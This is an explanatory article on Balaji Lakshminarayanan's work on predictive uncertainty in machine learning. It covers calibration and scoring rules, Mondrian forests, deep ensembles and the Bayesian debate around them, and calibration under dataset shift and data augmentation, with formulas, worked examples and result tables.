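# Balaji Lakshminarayanan on predictive uncertainty and knowing when models are wrong

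## Measuring confidence, and the early work on random forests (to 2016)

Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a machine-learning model is about its output for a given input, expressed as a probability distribution over the possible answers. Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant gives a malignant lesion a 95% probability of being benign. This single mistake proves little, since a classifier with good probabilities should be wrong on one in twenty of its 95% answers. But if it is wrong on one in three, a doctor cannot use the 95% to decide which photographs need a second look. Neural networks, the models behind most image recognition, are prone to this overconfidence. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite a large body of work in which researchers easily found or constructed inputs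 that left a network "highly confident yet wrong".

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a co-author of that paper, has spent much of his career on the problem. He did his PhD at the Gatsby Unit, a research centre at University College London, where he worked with Yee Whye Teh. According to Google Research's profile page, *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, he then moved to DeepMind and later to Google Brain. AMLD's conference biography, *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, still listed him at Google Brain in 2021. By August 2024 his affiliation was Google DeepMind, as listed on *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), a paper about image classifiers that resist deliberate tampering.

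### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it ranks first. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. To check this, researchers sort the answers on a test set into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

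ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 0.6 confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. Both groups are overconfident, but the ECE would be the same if both were underconfident by the same amounts, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If a wide group mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors can cancel and leave no gap.

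A worse problem is that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 70% of all lesions are benign, a program that outputs "benign, 70%" for every photograph is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its output gives the doctor no information about any particular patient.

A proper scoring rule deals with this. It is a score for probabilistic predictions that is best, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Two such rules recur throughout Lakshminarayanan's papers and the wider field. In both, lower is better:

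- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gave to what actually happened.
- Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)², where pₖ is the probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

If the true probabilities are qₖ, the expected Brier score of a forecast pₖ is Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² plus a term that does not depend on the forecast, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities, p = q. The expected NLL is likewise the sum of a term for the unavoidable randomness of the outcome and a penalty that is zero only at p = q.

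Suppose a classifier uses the photographs, giving half of them a 95% chance of being benign and the other half 45%, and both figures are accurate. It is calibrated, like the 70% program, so the two have the same ECE. But the classifier does better on both scoring rules, with an average NLL of about 0.44 against 0.61 (using natural logarithms) and an average Brier score of about 0.30 against 0.42.

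The NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When the classifier gives 95% to benign and the lesion is malignant, the NLL for that photograph is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. At 99.9% it would have been 6.9, and it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score never goes above 2. A few very confident errors can therefore dominate a model's average NLL and barely change its Brier score, which is a reason to look at both.

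### Where the uncertainty comes from

None of these scores shows why a model is unsure. *Quantifying and Estimating Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs through Iterative Prompting*, a seminar abstract by Kuzborskij about language models, uses the standard division between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the matter itself. A photograph too blurred to show the edge of a lesion leaves aleatoric uncertainty, and a million more training photographs of the same quality would not settle the diagnosis. If the photograph is sharp but shows a type of lesion that appeared only three times in training, the uncertainty is mostly epistemic, and more examples would reduce it.

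Epistemic uncertainty matters most when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. This happens in two ways, which call for different responses. Under dataset shift, as the term is used here, the inputs change but the possible labels stay the same. For example, a clinic's new camera may give every picture a yellow cast, but each lesion is still benign or malignant. The model should keep answering, and its confidence should fall in step with its accuracy. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data and often belongs to none of the known classes, like a photograph of a skin condition that was not in the training set. The classifier still has to divide 100% among the classes it has, so any answer it gives for that photograph will be wrong, and the doctor needs a warning instead. A 2021 dermatology paper that Google Research lists among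 Lakshminarayanan's publications addresses this case. Many skin conditions are too rare for a model to learn individually, but together they may be common enough to matter in a clinic.

### Mondrian forests

Lakshminarayanan approached these questions in his doctoral work through random forests, at first aiming for speed. A decision tree sorts an input by a series of questions about single features (is the patient over 40?), each of which cuts the space of possible inputs in two. It predicts from the training examples that end up in the same final region, or leaf. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown with some randomness so that their mistakes differ. Standard random forests need the whole dataset at once. Earlier online forests, which learn from data as it arrives, kept a list of candidate cuts at every leaf and split a leaf only once it had enough examples to choose between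 them. Each new leaf then needed fresh examples of its own, so these forests used far more data than ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy.

Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2014), in *Mondrian Forests*, did away with the waiting by choosing the cuts without looking at the labels. Their trees come from the Mondrian process, a random way of dividing space into nested boxes that Roy and Teh had introduced in 2009. To grow a tree on a fixed dataset, the algorithm does the following at each node, starting from the root:

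1. Find the smallest box that encloses the node's training points, and add up the lengths of its sides. Call the total L.
2. Draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate L, which makes the average wait 1/L, and add it to the split time of the node above. Large boxes tend to split early.
3. If the result exceeds a preset limit, the tree's lifetime, stop and make the node a leaf.
4. Otherwise choose a feature with probability proportional to the length of the box along it, cut at a uniformly random place on that side, and repeat the procedure for the two halves.

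These times represent the order of the cuts, not clock time, and that order makes it possible to extend the tree. It also matters that each cut applies only inside its box, which leaves the empty space outside undivided.

When a new training point falls outside the box at the root, the algorithm adds up how far the box would have to stretch in each direction to include it, and draws a second waiting time with that sum as its rate. If the new time is earlier than the existing cut's time, a new cut goes in above the old one, somewhere in the gap between the old box and the new point, and the old tree stays unchanged beneath it. Otherwise, the old cut extends across the enlarged box, the new point goes to its side of the cut, and the procedure repeats one level down. In the paper's worked example, the old cut has time 2.42 and the new draw is 1.01, so the new cut becomes the root.

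The resulting tree has the same distribution as one grown from scratch on all the data, because of a property of exponential waiting times. If two independent events have rates a and b, the time until the first one is exponential with rate a + b, and the event with rate b comes first with probability b/(a + b). Suppose the sides of the old box add up to 0.5 and the new point adds another 0.5. Over many random trees, the new cut comes first half the time. A tree grown from scratch would start with a box whose sides add up to 1.0, and its first cut would also land in the added part half the time. The same argument holds at every level, so the order in which the data arrive does not affect the tree's distribution. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors knew of no earlier online forest with this property.

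In tests on three standard datasets, with 100 trees per forest, Mondrian forests came very close to the accuracy of ordinary random forests trained on the same data, and were at least ten times faster than retraining those forests as each of 100 batches arrived. The accuracy is a little surprising, because Mondrian forests choose their cuts without using the labels. *Universal consistency and minimax rates for online Mondrian Forests* (2017) later supported the method with a proof that a modified version learns at the best possible worst-case rate when the target function is reasonably smooth. On a fourth dataset, of DNA sequences with 180 features, ignoring the labels did reduce accuracy. Mondrian forests did worse than ordinary random forests there, and improved significantly once the researchers kept only the 60 most relevant features.

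### Less certain far from the data

The 2014 experiments measured accuracy and speed but did not test the forest's probabilities, though the method already included a way to improve them. A test point outside the box at some node may branch off into a region of its own, just as a new training point might. The probability of this is 1 − exp(−Δη), where η is the point's distance outside the box, summed over the features, and Δ is the time between this node's split and the one above. With Δ = 0.5, a point 0.2 outside the box branches off about 10% of the time, and a point 4 outside about 86%. Any single random branching might produce an overconfident prediction, so the method uses an exact formula to average over all of them.

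In *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters*, which appeared at a conference the following year, Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2015) turned this into a method for predicting numbers. Each node holds a bell curve over the possible outcomes, and a prior ties the centre of each curve to that of the node above, more tightly deeper in the tree. The tree's prediction is a mixture of the curves along the path from root to leaf, each weighted by the chance that the point branches off there. A point surrounded by data reaches a leaf and gets a narrow curve based on its neighbours. A distant point probably branches off near the root, where the curve is wide and close to the prediction one would make before seeing any data.

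Ordinary forests have no such mechanism. The usual substitute is to measure how much the trees' predictions differ, but a point far from the data lands in the outermost leaf of every tree, and those leaves may well give similar predictions. In a small test with two input features, the standard random forest stayed confident in regions with no training data, while the Mondrian forest's uncertainty rose smoothly with distance from the data.

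The main test was predicting flight delays from eight features such as departure time, distance and the age of the aircraft. The comparison included Gaussian processes, the usual choice in statistics when uncertainty matters. The computation they need grows with the cube of the number of data points, so only approximations are practical at this scale, and the best available was the robust Bayesian committee machine (rBCM). The table gives results after training on the first 700,000 and the first 5 million flights, each tested on the next 100,000. "Coverage" is the share of actual delays that fell inside the model's 90% prediction interval, and should be 90%.

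| Method | Error, 700,000 | NLL, 700,000 | Coverage, 700,000 | Error, 5 million | NLL, 5 million | Coverage, 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rBCM | 27.1 | 9.1 | not reported | 35.5 | 8.8 | not reported |
| Standard random forest | 24.1 | 5.06 | 83% | 39.5 | 6.90 | 80% |
| Extremely randomized trees | 24.3 | 6.22 | 72% | 38.4 | 8.41 | 72% |
| Mondrian forest | 26.6 | 4.89 | 90% | 40.1 | 6.91 | 83% |

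The Mondrian forest's NLL is much better than rBCM's. It is slightly better than the standard random forest's on the smaller dataset and no better on the larger one, though the standard forest's NLL is a rough approximation, based on a bell curve fitted to the spread of its trees' predictions. The standard forest also made better point predictions on both datasets. The Mondrian forest had better coverage on 700,000 flights, where its intervals were the right width and the other forests' were too narrow.

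With 5 million flights, the Mondrian forest's intervals were also too narrow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed this to drift in the data. When they shuffled the flights so that training and test sets came from the same mixture, the errors of all the forests dropped to between 31 and 34. Wider intervals far from the training data help little if the new flights look like the old ones and only the delays have changed.

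The method's inventors acknowledge other limits. Such a forest cannot predict a value outside the range it has seen, and irrelevant features make its predictions worse because the cuts don't depend on the labels. It also needs more computation as the number of features grows. These limits make it a poor fit for photographs, which have many thousands of pixels, hardly any of them informative alone.

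Lakshminarayanan's 2016 thesis is titled *Decision trees and forests: a probabilistic perspective*, according to dblp's bibliography page *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*. The forest papers take this perspective, treating each tree as a source of probabilities that the forest averages with equal weight. In 2014, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguished this from Bayesian model averaging, which weights each tree by how well it accounts for the data. With unlimited data, the Bayesian weights would put all their weight on a single tree, whereas a forest keeps combining many trees and so can represent patterns that no single tree captures. They compared their forests with dynamic trees, a Bayesian method, and the forests were clearly more accurate on three of the four datasets, with the DNA data again the exception. Later in 2016, Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell applied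 the same equal-weight averaging to neural networks, a method now known as deep ensembles.

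## Deep ensembles and the dispute over why they work (2016 onwards)

In 2016 the leading approach to uncertainty in neural networks was Bayesian. Training an ordinary network produces one setting of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian neural network starts instead from a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. It then predicts by averaging over every setting:

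p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the answer, D the training data and w the weights. If the data leave many settings of the weights plausible and these give different answers for x, the average is spread out, which is how the method represents epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, and approximating it took a lot of computation. A popular approximation, variational inference, fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually a separate bell curve for each weight. Gal and Ghahramani pointed out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) that this doubles the number of parameters and slows training.

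Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo dropout, was the practical choice because it worked on networks already trained with dropout, without retraining. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training, to stop it from fitting the training data too closely. Engineers normally switch it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran each input through the network many times, averaged the answers and used their spread to measure uncertainty. They also proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process. In a test on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, a standard dropout network made a confident and senseless prediction far beyond the training period. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was no more sensible, but the spread was wide.

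Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubted the Bayesian interpretation of Monte Carlo dropout. A posterior has to depend on the data, but people often set the dropout rate by hand. Each pass also uses a different subset of the units, so Monte Carlo dropout can equally be seen as an average over many networks that share weights. This raised the question of how well an average over fully separate networks would perform.

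### The recipe

The method needs few changes to ordinary training:

1. Use a proper scoring rule as the training loss. The usual loss for classifiers, negative log-likelihood (NLL), already qualifies.
2. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each training example, compute the small change to the input that most increases the loss, and train on the altered copy as well. The change is 1% of the input's range in each dimension.
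3. Train M networks separately on all the data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. The recommended M is 5.
4. Average their predicted probabilities with equal weights.

Networks that predict a number need one more change. They usually output a single value and minimize squared error, which leaves no room for uncertainty. In a deep ensemble each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and minimizes the NLL of the corresponding bell curve, which is, up to a constant:

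(log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

A larger variance softens the penalty for a big error, but the log term makes it expensive to claim a large variance everywhere. The ensemble's prediction is the mixture of the M bell curves, which has this mean and variance:

μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

Suppose three networks predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with variance 0.5. The ensemble's mean is 2. Its variance is (1.5 + 4.5 + 9.5)/3 − 4, or about 1.167. Of this, 0.5 is the noise variance that each network predicts in the data, and the other 0.667 is the variance of the three means, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ.

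Older ensembles often used bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. A resample of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Losing the rest is reasonable when the members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks already differ because training can reach many different solutions, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

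### What the first experiments showed

On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the top-ranked answer was wrong 22.2% of the time with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. NLL fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789. Most of the gain came from the first four extra networks, which supports the choice of M = 5.

The team also compared the method with Monte Carlo dropout on ten standard datasets for predicting numbers. The ensemble had the better average NLL on eight and was within the error bars on the other two. The table gives NLL on five of the datasets, including two variants that help to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of ensembling. (NLL can be negative here because a narrow bell curve can have a density above 1.)

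| Dataset | Monte Carlo dropout | 5 networks, squared error | 1 network, NLL | 5 networks, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.68 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

On four of the five datasets, most of the improvement over the squared-error ensemble came from learning the variance, and a single network trained that way got nearly all of it. Disagreement between networks was a poor substitute for a learned variance. On a dataset of song release years, the 80% prediction intervals of five squared-error networks contained only 20% of the true values.

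The ensemble's point predictions were less impressive, with a higher root-mean-square error (RMSE) than dropout's on eight of the ten datasets, though the error bars mostly overlap. On Yacht, which concerns the resistance of sailing hulls, its NLL was better than dropout's (1.18 against 1.55) but its RMSE was worse (1.58 against 1.11). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed the higher RMSE to training on NLL instead of squared error. That explanation fits Energy, where training on squared error lowered the ensemble's RMSE from 2.09 to 1.61, but not Yacht, where it raised the RMSE to 2.78.

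The team trained networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on a mixture of digits and letters to see how they handled unfamiliar inputs. On a letter, a good model should spread its probability over the ten digits. As the ensemble grew, its predictions on letters became much less certain. Its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Monte Carlo dropout stayed almost fully confident on some letters, so even its high-confidence answers were often wrong on the mixture. The same pattern appeared when networks trained on photographed house numbers were tested on pictures of animals and vehicles.

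Adversarial training helped on the digits, but its benefit on house numbers faded as the ensemble grew, and it did little for the regression tasks. Later work mostly dropped it. Most researchers now use "deep ensemble" to mean the plain version, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starts.

### Separate starts reach different functions

The classical theory of such ensembles relied on bagging, so it was unclear why random starts should be enough. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) proposed an explanation based on the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of all the weights. This landscape has many low regions. Popular Bayesian approximations explore around one of them, while separate training runs end up in different ones.

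Fort and colleagues compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights, because two very different sets of weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the weights but not the function. They trained image classifiers from several random starts, saved copies along each run, and sampled more networks around each solution in four ways, including dropout and Gaussian distributions fitted to the recent weights. Copies and samples from the same run made similar predictions even when their weights were fairly far apart. Networks from different starts had similar accuracy but made different mistakes.

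A classifier can disagree with others just because it is inaccurate, so diversity is only useful at a given accuracy. Two ten-class classifiers that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 19% of images. Separately trained networks fell short of that theoretical limit but came closer to it than samples around one solution, which gained diversity mainly by losing accuracy. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

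It also persisted on unfamiliar images. For classifiers trained on animals and vehicles and shown house numbers, Fort and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions, which is zero when they are identical:

| Source of the networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Copies along one training run | 0.153 |
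| Bell curve with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Bell curve with independent weights | 0.034 |

Averaging nearly identical predictions does not reduce overconfidence, so these figures help explain why ensembles did better than the Bayesian approximations of the time. Sampling around each ensemble member improved results a little further, which suggests that variation within regions and between them are both useful.

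### Is it Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had called their method "non-Bayesian" for a reason that goes back to the work on random forests. With enough data, Bayesian averaging ends up relying on a single model, while an ensemble keeps combining several.

Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, and Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, rejected the contrast. They argued that the members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and fit the same data, so with enough data they should settle on one explanation, as a posterior does. Their more important argument was that Bayesian inference aims to compute the integral at the start of this section, and faithful samples from the posterior are not always the best way to do that. If two settings of the weights make the same predictions, the second adds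 almost nothing to the average, so with only a few networks it is better to take one from each of several regions of weight space.

Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small problem with one input, where 200 long runs of a slow, accurate sampling method closely approximated the true Bayesian prediction. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that prediction than variational inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer still, while extra variational samples made little difference. Wilson and Izmailov also proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a bell curve around each ensemble member and samples from it. MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than a deep ensemble and clearly outperformed one on heavily blurred images, but it needs more computation for each prediction.

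A good approximation in one small test is not a general guarantee, and Lakshminarayanan himself took part in work that found a mismatch. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, for which the result of training has an exact formula:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

X and Y are the training inputs and answers, and f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training. Θ, the neural tangent kernel, describes how much a correction at one input changes the output at another. Training adjusts f₀ until it fits the data. The result is a sample from a Bayesian posterior only if the values of f₀ at different inputs vary together in the pattern given by Θ. In a standard network, their variation matches only the final layer's contribution to Θ and lacks the contribution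 of the earlier layers.

The remedy adds the missing variation by giving each network an extra random function that training cannot change. In the infinite-width limit, the ensemble then samples from an exact posterior. He and colleagues proved that the corrected ensemble is never more confident than the standard one in that limit. On the flight-delay data from the Mondrian forest experiments, the corrected ensemble was slightly worse when the test flights came soon after the training period, and better as the gap grew. On digits and letters, its error among answers with at least 60% confidence was more than 15 percentage points lower, but its error on digits alone was about 0.2 points higher. With larger image classifiers, trained on objects and tested on both objects and house numbers, the two ensembles did not clearly differ in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong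 ones.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, dropped the assumption of infinite width. They described training as a search for a distribution Q over weights that minimizes

∫ ℓ(w) dQ(w) + λ D(Q, P)

where ℓ is the loss and D penalizes distance from a reference distribution P. If ℓ is the NLL, P the prior, λ = 1 and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best Q is the Bayesian posterior. A deep ensemble corresponds to λ = 0, with no penalty at all. Each network then simply rolls down to the nearest minimum, so the share of networks in a minimum depends on how many random starts lead there. A shallow minimum that catches 90% of the starts gets 90% of the networks, even if a much better one catches the rest. On this basis Wild and colleagues concluded that the method is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly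 accepted sense of the word".

Restoring the penalty means adding noise to training, and one version also makes the networks repel each other. In theory, both versions reach the right distribution given unlimited training time, though the repelling version also needs unlimited networks. Neither consistently beat plain ensembles on eight real datasets, apparently because real loss landscapes have far more minima than any ensemble has members. In an artificial example with 2,000 minima and 20 networks, 16 of the networks were each alone in a minimum whichever method was used, and noise only moved them slightly within those minima.

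The two camps disagree mainly about whether to call deep ensembles Bayesian, and less about the facts. Deep ensembles do not sample the posterior, but they can still approximate the Bayesian prediction better than methods designed to sample the posterior, at least in the cases researchers have been able to check. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) roughly capture the current state of the debate in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, where they describe the link between deep ensembles and Bayesian inference as one that holds "with certain caveats".

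### Would one bigger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) raised a more practical challenge in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. They measured uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and split an ensemble's uncertainty into its members' average uncertainty and their disagreement. Suppose one network gives a lesion a 90% chance of being benign and another gives it 50%. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's prediction is 70%, with uncertainty 0.42, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.08.

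Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between members is a separate signal of unfamiliar data. If it were, members should disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones with the same average uncertainty. Across 13 sets of networks, there was almost no difference. Disagreement rose on the unfamiliar images only because each network alone was less certain there. These images were new or corrupted pictures of the same classes, so the result bears more on dataset shift than on unknown classes, such as letters shown to a digit classifier.

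They also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single larger network of equal quality. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. Both also improved on a single small network for much the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one. Across well over a hundred classifiers, ensembles did no better on shifted data than single networks with the same performance on ordinary data. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a dependable way to improve a given network, since finding one large network that matches an ensemble can be difficult. Dern and colleagues later proved a related result for simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. An infinite ensemble of these networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network, and disagreement between members reflects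 how extra size would change the predictions.

Rahaman and Thiery showed in 2021 that ensembles can also harm calibration. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it falls below that average whenever they favour different answers. If one network gives benign 90% and another gives malignant 80%, the average is 55% for benign. Because averaging lowers confidence while usually raising accuracy, it reduces overconfidence but makes well-calibrated networks underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery saw the problem with networks trained on blends of images, a technique that already lowers confidence, and recommended correcting calibration after averaging.

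### Cheaper ensembles

Five networks need five times as much computation and storage as one, and several methods try to get the benefit with less. MIMO (multi-input multi-output), a 2021 method that Lakshminarayanan helped develop, trains one network to classify several unrelated images at once, with a separate output for each. The network has enough spare capacity to form nearly independent subnetworks. To make a prediction, the user feeds the same image into every input in a single pass and averages the outputs.

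BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix per layer among all members and gives each member two short vectors that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a member needs 2,000 numbers of its own instead of a million. Rank-1 Bayesian networks, which Lakshminarayanan helped develop, learn a probability distribution over those vectors.

Kirsch (2025) and Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) both reported that ensembles with shared weights can lose their diversity, which removes much of the reason to average their members' predictions. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call full deep ensembles the gold standard, but place them among the most computationally demanding methods.

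Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 paper *Ensemble everything everywhere* built an ensemble inside a single classifier to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake. Their classifier receives an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers, because a change that makes one layer's prediction wrong often leaves the others correct. They reported strong robustness without adversarial training, but independent researchers later found that attacks adapted to the method removed most of that robustness.

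## Tests on shifted and unfamiliar data (2018 to 2021)

Experiments in 2018 and 2019 showed that a network well calibrated on ordinary test data may not stay calibrated when the data changes, and that a model of the data itself does not always give unfamiliar inputs a low probability. Both findings contradicted common expectations, and Lakshminarayanan co-wrote the main paper on each.

### Calibration under dataset shift

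Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They used three kinds of data:

- **Images.** They rotated and shifted handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They also distorted photographs from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. There were 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, each at 5 strengths, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set.
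- **Text.** A classifier learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, and then received posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection.
- **Advertising.** A network learned from 37 million records to predict whether people would click on an ad. To imitate data that change over time, the team replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference and temperature scaling. The last of these is a cheap correction applied after training. A classifier computes a score zₖ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

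pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling replaces the usual temperature, T = 1, with the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data, and leaves the network unchanged. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing which class is most likely.

Suppose a network gives benign a score of 2 and malignant a score of 0, which means an 88% probability of benign. If such answers are right only 73% of the time on held-out photographs, setting T = 2 corrects the probability to 73%. If a new camera then blurs the pictures and answers with the same scores are right only 60% of the time, the formula still gives 73%. Blur may also shrink the scores, but there is no guarantee that they will shrink enough to match the drop in accuracy.

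The table shows results over the 80 distorted versions of ImageNet. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Median ECE | 75th-percentile ECE | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less than an ensemble did, and the difference grew as the distortion got stronger. Dropout had the second-best expected calibration error (ECE) but the worst Brier score of the four, because its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well but its predictions were less informative.

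Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether ensembles did well simply because they were bigger. They doubled the width of the plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 and saw no improvement under medium or heavy distortion. This is consistent with the later result of Abe and colleagues, who compared ensembles with single networks that were equally good on ordinary data, because doubling a network's width does not guarantee that it will match an ensemble on such data.

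Ensembles did not do best on every test. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily altered ones. It was less successful on larger problems. The team had trouble getting it to work on ImageNet, and it did poorly on the ad data. Dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles on the ad data once more than 60% of the categorical entries were random. Temperature scaling made results slightly worse there, with a median Brier score of 0.391 against 0.385 for the plain network.

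Computer-made distortions are convenient because the correct label stays the same, but they may not resemble the changes that occur in practice. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) made this criticism of the 2019 benchmark in *Trust Issues* and ran tests on hospital records. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, leaving out groups such as patients with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, then checked whether the models were less certain about these groups. No method, including deep ensembles, reliably detected the missing groups, except for newborns, who differed most from the other patients.

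This failure is not always a problem, since a model may predict well for a group it has never seen. Ulmer and colleagues found a failure that is harder to excuse when they multiplied one measurement at a time by factors of up to 10,000. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For most methods, the AUROC fell well below 0.5 as the values became more extreme, so the models were more certain about corrupted records than about real ones. The few exceptions included two simple models of the inputs themselves, which did not predict deaths.

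### Training on altered images

Another approach is to prepare the network for shift during training. Networks trained on distorted images tend to memorize those particular distortions and gain little on others, so *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) uses more varied ones. It makes three copies of each training image, applies one to three random operations such as rotation to each copy, blends the copies, and then blends the result with the original. It does this twice per image and penalizes the network if its predictions for the two blends differ from its prediction for the original. The team left out operations that resembled the test distortions.

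Across four network designs, AugMix reduced the average error on distorted CIFAR-10 images from 29.0% to 12.5%. Calibration error fell from 23.0% to 8.5%, measured with a variant of the ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving large gaps more weight. Mixup, an older technique, also reduced calibration error on distorted images, to 11.4%, but raised it on ordinary images from 5.7% to 13.9%.

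Mixup blends two training images and their labels. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog", so the network learns to avoid full confidence. This can help a single overconfident network, but averaging several networks' predictions lowers confidence further. Rahaman and Thiery found that ensembles trained this way become underconfident, and so did Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*. The table gives Wen and colleagues' results for deep ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10.

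| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary images | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 0.062 | 0.080 |
| CAMixup | 97.0% | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| AugMix | 97.4% | 0.006 | 0.033 |

Adding Mixup to the ensemble increased accuracy but made the expected calibration error on ordinary images almost eight times as large. It did not harm calibration this way on distorted images, because the ensemble was overconfident there and Mixup lowered its confidence.

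Wen and colleagues proposed CAMixup as a remedy. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with average confidence for every class on held-out images, then applies Mixup in the next pass only to classes where the model is overconfident. Cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, got Mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. With BatchEnsemble, one of the ensembles that need fewer computing resources, CAMixup reduced the ECE to 0.012, compared with 0.018 without any Mixup. With deep ensembles, it repaired most but not all of the damage to calibration.

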